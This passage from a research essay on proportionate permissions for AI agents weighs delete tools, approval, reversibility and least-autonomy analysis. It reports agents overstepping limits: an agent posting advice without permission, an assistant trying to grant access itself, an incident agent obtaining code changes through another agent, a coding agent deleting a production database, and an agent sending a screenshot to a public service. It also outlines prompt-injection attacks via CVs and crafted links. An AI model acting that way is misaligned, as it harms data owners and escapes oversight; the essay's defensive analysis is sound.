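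Vuppala's dashboard example suggests how to limit the permission further. After the employee confirms her request, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single access request. The permission works once and expires if unused. For the HR assistant, the permitted action would be submitting one request to erase one application. Biometric Update also warns that a confirmation is worthless if the agent can click the button itself. For riskier requests, it suggests requiring something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey, a login credential stored on the person's own device.

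With a recovery period, an applicant who wants their data erased has to wait. The company should tell the applicant when the deletion becomes final and keep recruiters from seeing the data until then. Local law may determine how long the delay can be. The assistant also must not be able to erase the recoverable copy, or the loss from a mistake would go back up to $2,000.

The assistant that passes still has a delete function and is open to the public, but it lets applicants do only what they are already entitled to ask for. This is consistent with Microsoft's rule because the assistant gives them no authority over other people's records.

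### Which results survive other figures

These figures are invented, so the size of each margin matters more than the result. HSE warns that such inputs may be wrong by a factor of three, which is a useful figure to check the margins against.

| Case | Benefit ÷ expected loss | If one figure is wrong by a factor of three |
|---|---|---|
| SRE agent, internal logs only | 25 | Still passes |
| SRE agent, outsiders' text as well | 0.83 | Could pass |
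| HR assistant, staff only | 2.5 | Could fail |
| HR assistant, public, any record | 0.1 | Still fails |
| HR assistant, public, own record, recoverable | 10 | Still passes |

The two uncertain results need better evidence. The SRE agent passes if outsiders' text causes two wrongful replacements a month rather than three. The staff-only HR assistant fails if k is 3, which is a reasonable choice when the people at risk are applicants who gain nothing from the tool.

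Whatever the figures, adding users who only misuse the tool can't make an unacceptable deployment acceptable. An acceptable deployment also stays acceptable when it adds a safeguard that reduces misuse without hindering useful work.

A tool can still be acceptable when its audience is public, because a wider audience may also bring more useful work. If the public HR assistant handled 50 valid deletions a month instead of five, the benefit would be $1,000, which would just match the expected loss even without the safeguards. But this assumes that ten times as many requests would cause no additional mistakes, which is unlikely, so the safeguards are a much better reason to approve the tool than the extra traffic.

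### Are internal audiences safe?

Limiting an agent to staff makes m smaller, because employees are fewer than internet users, the company knows who they are, and most of them don't want to harm it. But m is still not zero, so staff-only access may not be enough to justify keeping a powerful tool.

Employees can cause harm without meaning to, even when no attacker is involved. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes how an engineer at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague used an agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer without permission. When an employee followed the advice, large amounts of data became visible to engineers who weren't authorised to see it. Vuppala saw a milder case while testing a company assistant that could file requests for access. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and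 the deadline was the next day, and the assistant tried to grant the access itself.

An attacker might also take over an employee's account. Krebs on Security (2025) reported security breaches involving Paradox.ai employees in Vietnam, soon after the company described the McHire problem as an isolated incident. The staff-only figures above are based on one record per wrongful deletion, but someone with a recruiter's account could delete many. If the attacker deleted 50 before anyone noticed, the loss would be $100,000. The monthly benefit of $100 would justify that risk only if such an attack happened less than once in 1,000 months, or about 83 years. A limit of two deletions a day would reduce the loss considerably and hardly affect staff who need about five a month.

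Outsiders can sometimes get into an internal tool without an account. Tens of thousands of McKinsey consultants use Lilli, the firm's internal AI platform. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that in February 2026 an autonomous agent from CodeWall targeted Lilli without any login details. The agent found 22 points where the platform accepted requests without checking who had sent them. It then used a flaw in how the platform handled database queries to gain full read and write access. Like the McHire case, this was an ordinary security fault, but it gave an outsider access to a system meant only for staff.

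Text from outside is probably the easiest risk to overlook, because it can cause harm even when the person using the agent is honest. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) summarises a flaw in an assistant that companies provide to their employees. An attacker could steal emails and authentication codes by using a crafted link that combined a prompt injection with ordinary web flaws. Microsoft fixed it, but OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that in August the company had to patch another flaw involving a crafted link. Security researchers at Varonis discovered both flaws, so these cases show that such attacks are possible, but not how often criminals use them.

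The staff-only HR assistant has the same weakness if it reads CVs. A recruiter might ask it to summarise an application that contains a hidden instruction to delete the other candidates' records. The estimate of 0.02 wrongful deletions a month is reasonable only if outsiders' text can't influence the delete tool. If it can, the reviewer should use an estimate closer to the one for the public assistant, even though only HR staff can log in.

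## Can tools be judged one at a time?

Suppose the company wants its public HR assistant to arrange interviews as well as answer questions. The assistant now has to read CVs to match each applicant with a suitable interviewer. It also has to read the interview calendar, which lists the other candidates' names and times, and send emails to confirm appointments. Each tool serves the new purpose, so a reviewer who looked at them one by one might approve all three.

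Together, the three tools let an applicant steal the list of candidates. He uploads a CV containing a hidden instruction to look up everyone in the calendar and email him their names. The assistant reads the instruction with the first tool, finds the names with the second and sends them with the third.

### The lethal trifecta

The software developer Simon Willison gave this combination its name. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three properties that are dangerous together:

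- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, which means any text or image that an attacker could control;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one sequence of text, and can't reliably tell who wrote which part. Filters that look for hidden instructions stop only some attacks. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which researchers attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one. The original reports put attackers' success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the researchers got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Removing one of the three properties is therefore safer than relying on a filter.

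Counting tools doesn't show whether an agent has all three parts of the trifecta. The attack on private GitHub repositories described earlier used a single connector, which could read public issues, open private repositories and publish what it found. External communication is also easy to overlook. Willison points out that a tool can leak data just by loading an image from an attacker's website or showing the user a link to click. Parkinson and colleagues describe the trifecta as a property of an agent's combined capabilities, not of any single call.

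The easiest property to remove from the HR assistant is its access to private data. A calendar that shows only free slots would let it arrange interviews without seeing any names. Removing the email tool wouldn't be enough, because the assistant would still answer in the chat window, where the person reading may be the attacker. Sending emails only to the address on file would have stopped the Instagram takeovers, but it wouldn't help here because this attacker's own address is on file.

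Other combinations besides the trifecta are dangerous too. OpenAI advises reviewing each capability both alone and with the others. It gives the example of a tool for running shell commands paired with unrestricted network access. An agent with both may be able to get around controls on its other tools.

### The Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. A hidden instruction to cancel every other candidate's interview would do harm without sending anything out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers such cases with broader properties. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these:

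- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a job needs all three, the agent shouldn't work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the company needs another reliable check. Meta proposes the rule until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. The name comes from a 2019 rule for programmers of the Chromium browser, which allows at most two of the following: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (*Chromium Docs*, quoted in Willison, 2025).

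One of Meta's examples is a public travel assistant that searches the web (A) and holds its user's private information (B). The example limits C by requiring the user to confirm every booking or payment and by preventing the assistant from visiting web addresses it has constructed itself, which could contain stolen data.

The rule restricts the public HR assistant more than the travel assistant. A reply to the travel assistant's user leaks nothing, because the private information belongs to that user. But the HR assistant's user may be an attacker, and the calendar contains other people's data, so every reply counts as external communication. The HR assistant therefore has both A (untrusted input) and C (external communication) from launch, and it can't also have unsupervised access to other candidates' data.

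The rule is harder to apply to the assistant that erases an applicant's own record on request. On a literal reading, the assistant has all three properties, because it reads applicants' text, works on the HR database and deletes records. A person would therefore have to approve each deletion, even though the benefit of allowing the assistant to delete records was ten times the expected loss. The conflict mostly disappears if B depends on what the agent can reach rather than on which system it connects to. The deletion tool can reach only the requester's own record, which the requester is entitled to have erased. But treating B as either present or absent leaves open how narrow the access must be before B no longer applies.

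Willison liked the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled the overlap of A and C "safe", because an agent that reads an attacker's text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without B can only change systems that don't matter for its user's security. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". This answers most of the objection, but B then covers almost everything worth protecting, so someone has to decide what is sensitive before the rule is useful.

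### Mistakes without an attacker

Neither the trifecta nor the Rule of Two prevents an agent from destroying data by mistake. Meta's examples include a coding agent that changes production systems with little human involvement. It satisfies the rule because it reads only data from authors the company trusts, but it could still delete the wrong database. Grigorev's agent could also access and change production, and one of Grigorev's own old files misled it without any attacker being involved.

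Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover risks such as agent mistakes and excessive privileges, and calls the rule a supplement to least privilege.

In the inequality n·v ≥ k·m·L, breaking up a dangerous combination reduces only the part of m that comes from prompt injection. For an SRE agent that reads nothing outsiders can write, most of m may come from honest mistakes. Passing the Rule of Two is therefore not evidence that a delete tool is proportionate.

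### Splitting the work between agents

The company might try to satisfy the rule by dividing the work between two agents. The first reads the CVs and writes a short summary of each, but has no access to the calendar. The second reads the summaries and the calendar and sends the emails, but never sees a CV. The second agent could still read an attacker's text, because the first may copy a hidden instruction from a CV into a summary.

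Giving one agent the properties at different times has a similar problem, because the agent may remember what it read. In the design that Parkinson and colleagues propose, a session therefore keeps every property it has ever had, and any sub-agents inherit them. In their simulated attack, an agent lost access to private repositories just after minute 110, but at minute 125 the software still blocked it from publishing to a public one. The simulation only illustrates the design. The restriction would block legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository, unless an owner granted an exception or a trusted program cleaned the material and passed it to a new session.

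This works when one system starts all the agents and keeps track of them, but companies also connect agents that different teams built for different purposes. Parkinson and colleagues leave open how to stop a chain of such agents from holding more authority than any one of them could hold alone.

### The theory of least autonomy

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a four-step analysis to look for these chains before deployment. It uses "autonomy" to mean what an agent can reach, including through other agents, not how long it can work without a check.

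The first is to arrange the company's resources in a tree, with the company at the top, then divisions, teams and individual resources.

The second is to measure the distance between any two actions, a and b:

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1).

Here D is the depth of the lowest point in the tree that contains both resources, counting the top as 0. Two resources that share only the company get 1/2, two in the same division get 1/8, and two in the same team get 1/32. F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the more sensitive resource. The value d measures how far apart two resources are, not how much harm an action could do, so "span" is a clearer name for it than Parisel's "blast radius".

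The third step is to draw an influence graph. One agent can influence another if it can write something that the other reads, or if the two can send each other messages. Parisel counts a message link in both directions, because requests and replies can both carry a prompt injection. The strength of a link through a shared resource is the largest span between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. The strength of a message link is the largest span between any of the two agents' actions. The graph keeps only links with a strength at or above a threshold, θ, that the company chooses.

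The last step is to work out each agent's effective autonomy. This is everything the agent can do itself, plus everything that can be done by any agent it can reach by following the links.

A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions. First, the span of each agent's effective autonomy must not exceed a cap, which the company also chooses. Second, the company must have explicitly authorised every link. Third, no two agents may be able to combine their powers to defeat an approval or cross a boundary the company wants to keep. In one of Parisel's examples, an agent that needs a release approved also writes the evidence that the approving agent reads. Both agents are under the cap, but the first can influence the decision on its own request.

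### Three agents in a chain

Suppose applicants can tell the HR assistant that the careers website is broken. The assistant files a fault report. A support agent reads it, checks the website's status page and files a repair request. The SRE agent reads the request and can replace a server.

| Agent | Can read | Can write or change |
|---|---|---|
| HR assistant | Applications | Applications, fault reports |
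| Support agent | Fault reports, website status | Repair requests |
| SRE agent | Repair requests, servers | Servers |

The recruitment team, in the people division, owns the applications and fault reports. In the technology division, the support team owns the website status and repair requests, and the production team owns the servers. Let F be 1.75 for the applications and servers, and 1 for everything else.

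The HR assistant can influence the support agent through the fault reports. The largest span between what the assistant can write and what the support agent can read is between the applications and the website status. These have only the company in common, so the strength of the link is 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875. The support agent can influence the SRE agent through the repair requests. These are in the same division as the servers, so the strength of that link is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875.

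Parisel's own example uses a threshold of 0.21875 and a cap of 0.5. With these values, both links count, though the second barely does.

| Agent | Span of its own actions | Span of its effective autonomy | Under the cap of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR assistant | 0.055 | 0.875 | Only on its own |
| Support agent | 0.5 | 0.875 | Only on its own |
| SRE agent | 0.219 | 0.219 | Yes |

All three agents pass if a reviewer considers them separately. But the links between them extend the HR assistant's effective autonomy to replacing servers, although nobody gave it a tool for that. An applicant could word a fault report so that the support agent passes on a false claim, and the SRE agent might then replace a healthy server.

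### What the spans leave out

The analysis is good at finding this route but poor at showing how much it matters. If the company removed the SRE agent, the HR assistant's span would still be 0.875, because the assistant could still influence an agent that reads the website's status page. Reading that page and replacing a server have the same effect on the span.

The problem is worse for a delete tool, because two actions on the same resource have a span of zero even if one reads it and the other destroys it. The company could give the SRE agent the power to erase its servers permanently without changing any number in the table. Parisel acknowledges this limit and leaves a scale of severity to future work. His sensitivity labels also cover confidentiality and integrity but not availability, which is usually the first concern in an outage.

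The result can also depend on how the company draws the tree. If the repair requests belonged to the production team, the second link would have a strength of only 0.055 and drop out of the graph. The HR assistant would no longer count as able to reach the servers, though an applicant's words would still reach the SRE agent by the same path. Raising the threshold to 0.25 would have the same effect.

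Parisel presents the theory as a design-stage screening tool, so a positive result is a reason to examine a set of agents, not proof that anything is wrong. The theory doesn't represent time, the state of a piece of work or approvals that depend on conditions. He tests it only on an invented company, and nobody seems to have published a field trial. We therefore don't know how many of the routes it flags would be dangerous, or how many dangerous ones it would miss.

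### A new model with the old tools

Anthropic's incident-response agent gained a capability through another agent. It couldn't change code itself. After it moved from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5, with no new tools, it asked a second agent over Slack for a fix, which a human then reviewed.

Anthropic's staff later read the agent's recorded reasoning. According to Clinton, the agent noted that it had done what it was asked and that the human hadn't arrived, then considered fixing the problem.

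If a reviewer had treated Slack as a message link, Parisel's method would have connected the two agents while the first still ran on Opus 4. The better model led the agent to use a route that already existed. That route is easier to spot in hindsight, because the method would also have linked the incident agent to every other agent it could message in Slack.

A reviewer should therefore work out the capability set from what the permissions and connections allow, and use model ability only to estimate how often the agent will use them. A new model mainly changes n and m in the inequality, and it could change m in either direction. Clinton reports that newer models are better at resisting prompt injections, but they may also find routes that an older model missed.

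OpenAI's checklist calls for a new review when an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or a new execution environment. Anthropic hadn't given its agent any of these four, and the checklist doesn't mention a new model. A change of model should also prompt a review, because the old estimates of n and m may no longer hold.

Clinton says the worst result of the new behaviour is an uploaded code change that contains a line from the production logs. That seems too optimistic, because a reviewer in a hurry during an incident could also approve a faulty fix. Still, Anthropic has found the route useful enough to keep. A capability that an agent gains through others isn't necessarily excess. If the company wants to keep it, the agent's written purpose should include it, and someone should weigh its risks as they would for a new tool.

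### Where to stop counting

If 20 agents share one chat service, there are 190 pairs that could exchange messages. Under Parisel's method, each agent counts as having the powers of all the others if the links are strong enough. An agent that only posts the canteen menu would then count as able to replace servers, which doesn't help the company decide which agents to fix.

Raising the threshold would shorten the list, but it removes links by distance in the tree and could drop the most harmful ones. A better way to narrow the search is OpenAI's advice to trace the path from untrusted text to a consequential effect, then find the independent boundary that limits it. The reviewer starts with agents that read what outsiders write, follows their links, and stops at any control that works regardless of what the agents say to each other.

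Several controls could end the chain that starts with the HR assistant:

- The assistant could file fault reports by choosing from a fixed list, such as "page doesn't load" or "upload fails". An attacker could still make a false report but couldn't include an instruction.
- The company could apply Microsoft's rule that an agent must never widen its caller's authority. An applicant has no right to have a server replaced, so the request would fail however many agents passed it on. This requires each agent to pass on who made the original request.
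- The SRE agent could replace a server only if the platform's own health check shows that it has failed. A false report would then cost one unnecessary check.

With the health check in place, the HR assistant and the canteen agent no longer need to count as able to replace servers, although all the links still exist.

A reviewer who starts only from outsiders' text would miss honest mistakes, which can spread through the same links. For example, if the support agent misreads the status page, it may request a repair that nobody needs. The reviewer should therefore also work backwards from the few actions that would do the most damage, such as deleting a customer database, and list every agent that could cause them. This is manageable even in a company with hundreds of connected agents, provided that only a few can perform such actions directly.

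## Can human approval or reversibility justify a powerful tool?

Once a company knows which of its agents can do the most damage, it can take away the dangerous tool or keep it and add safeguards. Clinton advises anyone whose main fear is a deleted production database to remove the tool, because an agent won't attempt an action that isn't in its tool list. Microsoft's Azure engineers argue that restriction is "only half the answer". An agent may make hundreds of tool calls during one incident, and if a person has to approve every meaningful action, that person is still operating the system "one click at a time".

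Suppose a company has an agent that deletes disks it pays for but no longer uses. Compared with having the agent list the disks for staff to delete, the delete tool saves £25 on each of 40 disks a month, so n·v is £1,000. But once every five months the agent deletes a disk that somebody needed, which costs £10,000 on average. With a caution factor of 3, k·m·L is 3 × 0.2 × £10,000 = £6,000. (These figures are invented.) The company should remove the tool unless a safeguard can reduce k·m·L to less than £1,000.

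### What each safeguard changes

Approval lowers m, because a person can refuse a wrongful deletion. It also lowers n·v slightly, because reviewing takes time and reviewers turn down some legitimate requests. Recovery lowers L but doesn't affect m. For the disk agent to pass, reviewers would have to catch at least 83% of the wrongful deletions, or recovery would have to cut the average loss to £1,667.

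Logging mostly shortens the time it takes to respond. That lowers L if the harm is still growing, for example if an agent is working through a list of 40 disks and someone stops it after the third. Logging does little if a single call does all the damage. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents that all reacted to the same price rise. A circuit breaker halted them once their observed losses reached the company's limit. When loss data reached the breaker 50 time steps late, final losses were 2.2 times the limit. A control that set aside the likely unrecoverable loss before each purchase kept every run within the limit, although the simulation gave it accurate estimates of that loss.

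OWASP similarly counts fewer functions, narrower permissions and human approval as ways to prevent excessive agency, while logging and rate limits only reduce the damage. It doesn't list recovery, but recovery belongs with logging and rate limits because it also only reduces the damage.

None of these safeguards can justify giving the public HR assistant a tool for deleting servers, because it has no useful uses there.

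### How well people review requests

Users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic connects this with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

The approval rate doesn't show how well people review requests, because careful reviewers would also approve most requests if most are safe. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests and someone who never reads them approves 100%. To estimate m, a company needs to know what share of the dangerous requests people refuse.

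Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. It reports that users approve 97% of prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. The rejected plans suggest that people do engage with some requests, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is unsafe. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, once in each session, replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

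The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. Even so, the true rate for routine prompts would have to be about six times the measured rate to justify the disk agent's tool.

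People judge an agent's requests better when they have more information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests. Some requests looked harmless but completed something the user had forbidden. In one scenario, the user allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices.

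| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

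Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last step may have helped too, but the results are also consistent with no effect. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers using either of the last two displays approved 7 unsafe requests out of 30.

Half the requests in this experiment were unsafe, and the volunteers had nothing to do except review requests. That may be why they refused 45% of unsafe requests even with a short description, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The two studies used different requests, so this is only a guess, but a company shouldn't expect the volunteers' refusal rate from an engineer who sees one bad request a month.

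More detail doesn't always help a reviewer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, found that people missed small but serious errors in a wordy list of its steps. For the disk agent, a useful prompt would show who owns the disk, when anyone last used it, and whether a tested backup exists. The reviewer should also be able to change the request. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an option in Amazon's Bedrock Agents that lets a person modify an action before it runs. With a similar option, the disk agent's reviewer could take three disks off a list of 40 and approve the rest.

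A company also shouldn't treat past approvals as a reason to stop asking for approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust, so a system that learned from those approvals could grant an agent more authority because its users were tired.

### Automated review

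Claude Code's auto mode hands most approvals to a classifier, a separate model that checks an action before it runs. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the paid testers. It did somewhat worse on real work, missing 17% of the 52 cases Anthropic collected in which Claude had tried to do more than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so it would block very little of the disk agent's useful work.

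A classifier that missed 17% of wrongful deletions would bring the disk agent's k·m·L down to £1,020, just above the £1,000 benefit. The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, too few to tell whether k·m·L is really above or below the benefit. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. The classifier is better than a typical user who clicks through prompts, but it may not be better than an engineer who reads three requests a week and knows the systems involved.

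### What can be undone

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were:

- someone or something has recorded the earlier state in full;
- whoever is responsible for the action can put that state back without another person's help;
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, shows why the second condition matters. In April 2026, a coding agent in the tool Cursor reportedly deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The agent was working in a test environment but had a broad access token for Railway, the company's cloud provider. PocketOS couldn't restore the data itself. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*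 reports that Railway eventually did, and that it extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before carrying out deletions.

The data came back, but PocketOS couldn't have counted on that when it gave the agent the token. In a forum thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer asked for the same help after accidentally deleting a group of tables. The reply was that the two cases are very different. Railway's snapshot protects against deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, but this customer had deleted tables inside a working database. A company therefore has to test recovery for each way its agent can delete something.

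*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, 40% of cases were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to fix and 31% were easy to fix. The real share of unrecoverable cases is probably lower, because few people publicly report losing a file they quickly recovered.

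Suppose restoring a disk costs £200 and losing one permanently still costs £10,000. Recovery alone would then justify the disk agent's tool if recovery succeeded slightly more than 85% of the time. The table combines different recovery rates with the approval rates from the two experiments.

| Safeguard | k·m·L | Compared with the £1,000 benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | £6,000 | Fails |
| Approval that catches 13.6% of mistakes | £5,184 | Fails |
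| Approval that catches 75.8% of mistakes | £1,452 | Fails |
| Recovery that works 60% of the time | £2,472 | Fails |
| The previous two together | £598 | Passes |
| Recovery that works 95% of the time | £414 | Passes |

The two weaker safeguards, human approval and backups, are enough together only if they fail independently, and they may not. If the company's records wrongly mark a disk as unused, the reviewer will probably approve its deletion, and the backup team may have stopped copying it for the same reason.

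Recovery also has a time limit. A deleted disk that held the annual accounts might not be missed until the following year, long after a 30-day holding period has ended. Agents often give no warning. Zhong and colleagues found that in 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

Restoring old data can cause a second loss. In one set of tests, Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, added a later change by someone else, and then restored the original copy. The file matched its starting state exactly, but the other person's work was gone. Merging the versions could undo the agent's edit and keep the other person's work if the two changes were in separate paragraphs, but it left overlapping changes for someone to resolve. For a database in constant use, the loss L should therefore include everything customers entered between the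 backup and the restoration.

Reversibility is also hard to judge from a tool's description. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools on a five-level scale, where a higher rating means the tool's effects are harder to undo. When Sufi later reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance, only 75 matched the draft, and 67 of the others were higher. A company that isn't sure whether an effect is reversible should assume it is permanent until the company has tested the recovery.

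### Why disclosure is different

Restoring a backup cannot undo the disclosure of private data. Microsoft reports that its agent once had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it sent the screenshot to a free text-recognition service it found on the public internet. This was only a test image, but if it had shown customer data, the company could not have taken it back, even though the agent hadn't deleted or changed anything.

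A company can sometimes limit the consequences of a leak. If an agent leaks a password, the owner can change it so the old one no longer works. But if the HR assistant reveals interview notes, the company can't take back a blunt remark that an applicant has already read about himself and perhaps shown to others.

For such data, L stays high whatever the company does afterwards, so the company has to lower m instead. It can withhold access, narrow what the agent can read, or have someone check each message before the agent sends it. Deleting a disk can be much less serious than reading one, even though "delete" looks like the more dangerous permission.

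### Five levels of autonomy for one delete tool

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's abilities. It defines five levels by the role left to the user. The disk agent could have the same model, delete tool and permissions at every level.

| Level | The user's role | How the disk agent would work |
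|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An employee chooses a disk and tells the agent to delete it |
| 2 | Collaborator | The employee and the agent divide the list, and the employee can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and runs the clean-up, and asks the employee which projects have ended |
| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses the disks and asks the employee to approve the deletions |
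| 5 | Observer | The agent deletes disks on its own, and the employee can only read the log or switch it off |

The essay recommends level 1 for high-stakes work and level 4 for tasks with many lower-stakes decisions. It says level 5 could be justified in a closed environment where the agent can't affect the outside world. The company doesn't have to choose a higher level just because it has a better model.

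The levels describe what the employee is supposed to do, not how well they do it. The essay raises the question of how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" at level 4, and notes that an agent that needs only a simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs none. If the employee catches 5% of mistakes, the disk agent has almost the same m at level 4 as at level 5. In that case, the approval also does little to limit the maximum completed effect, because the decision isn't really independent.

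Many users stop approving each action as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns rather than 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that they still supervise the agent, but in a different way. That may work well for writing code, where someone can correct a bad edit later, but it works less well for permanently erasing a disk, because the data is lost before anyone interrupts.

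The company can set a different level for each step of the job. It could let the agent search for unused disks at level 5 and move them to a recoverable holding area at level 4, but keep permanent erasure at level 1.

### Where the two positions agree

Clinton and the engineers at Microsoft both want controls that the agent can't change and human review of the most serious actions. Clinton requires human review of any destructive or irreversible decision if the agent's connections bring in information from untrusted sources. He would let an email agent that also searches the web write drafts but not send them automatically. Microsoft calls human review the right boundary for irreversible, high-consequence actions, and for now its agent can't delete Azure resources.

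Their advice also partly concerns different products. An administrator can easily remove one action from a connection to a document store, but removing one from an agent that works through a command line is much harder. That may be why Anthropic relies on a classifier for Claude Code.

If irreversible actions are rare, people could review them carefully and let the rest proceed without review. Anthropic examined almost a million tool calls by its business customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. But Claude made these estimates from single calls, and Anthropic couldn't always tell whether an action was real or simulated.

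However, sorting actions by reversibility didn't reduce the number of approval prompts in one analysis. Waghmare and Sufi applied a reversibility-based rule to records of 1,209 harmless agent runs. The rule would have triggered 1,904 prompts, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. Part of the reason may be that the reversibility rule also requires approval for actions whose effects are only partly reversible, and treats unfamiliar tools as irreversible.

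Zhong and colleagues built an experimental file system, YoloFS, that reduces interruptions by holding an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. It asks permission during the work only for sensitive access. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. This approach combines approval with recovery, because the user reviews the actual changes before they become permanent. It works for files on one computer, but it can't undo an email or a payment that has already gone out.

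The real disagreement is about actions between these extremes, such as stopping a server or deleting a disk that the company can probably restore. Four measurements would help to settle it:

- the share of harmful requests that the company's own reviewers catch during normal work, when such requests are rare;
- the share that a classifier misses on production systems, from far more than 52 cases;
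- the share of deleted resources that staff can fully restore in drills, and how long it takes;
- the amount of useful work that the company loses when it removes the tool.

The company with the disk agent could collect most of this in a few months. It could add harmless test disks to the approval list to see whether reviewers notice them, and test recovery by restoring a random sample of deleted disks. If well over 85% of recoveries succeed, including those of disks that nobody misses for months, the agent can delete disks without asking. If fewer succeed, and reviewers don't catch enough mistaken deletions to compensate, the agent should only list the disks.

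## Should capabilities be fixed at deployment or set for each task?

The disk agent has one job, so the company can decide once what it may do. Suppose the company also gives its finance staff an assistant that looks up the travel policy, emails customers about late payments and prepares reports from the accounts database. Each permission serves the assistant's purpose. But if the assistant always has all of them, it can email the accounts to a stranger while looking up the travel policy, a task that needs neither the database nor email.

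A set of permissions that covers every task includes more than almost any single task needs, and the excess tends to grow as the agent takes on more kinds of work. The company can accept the excess, compute a new set for each task, or let the agent get temporary extra access while it works.

| | Fixed role | Permissions per task | Elastic authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the decision | At deployment | Before each task | During the task |
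| Who or what decides | A person | A program that reads the task description | A program that applies limits set by a person |
| How long access lasts | Until someone changes the role | Until the task ends | Until a short lease ends |
| Main weakness | Excess authority during most tasks | Wrong or manipulated guesses about the task | Nobody has tested it in practice |

Companies give employees fixed roles because changing their access before every task would take too long. An agent's task usually arrives as text, so a program can read it and choose the permissions in about a second or less.

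### Permissions computed for each task

In September 2026, the independent researcher Halil Burak Noyan tested a system that sets an agent's permissions for each task in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. The system grants a permission only if three layers agree. A role limits the permissions any agent in a department may have. A classifier reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. A set of prohibitions removes dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests.

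The test used 600 invented tasks from six departments of a fictional company. Each task had a label listing which of 15 permissions it needed, and an independent expert who relabelled tasks agreed almost completely with the original labels. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. He weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by its risk, and the 15 weights added up to 31 points.

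| Arrangement | Weighted permissions withheld | Tasks missing a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything granted | 0% | 0% |
| Department role | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier alone | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| Role, classifier and prohibitions | 84.4% | 23% |

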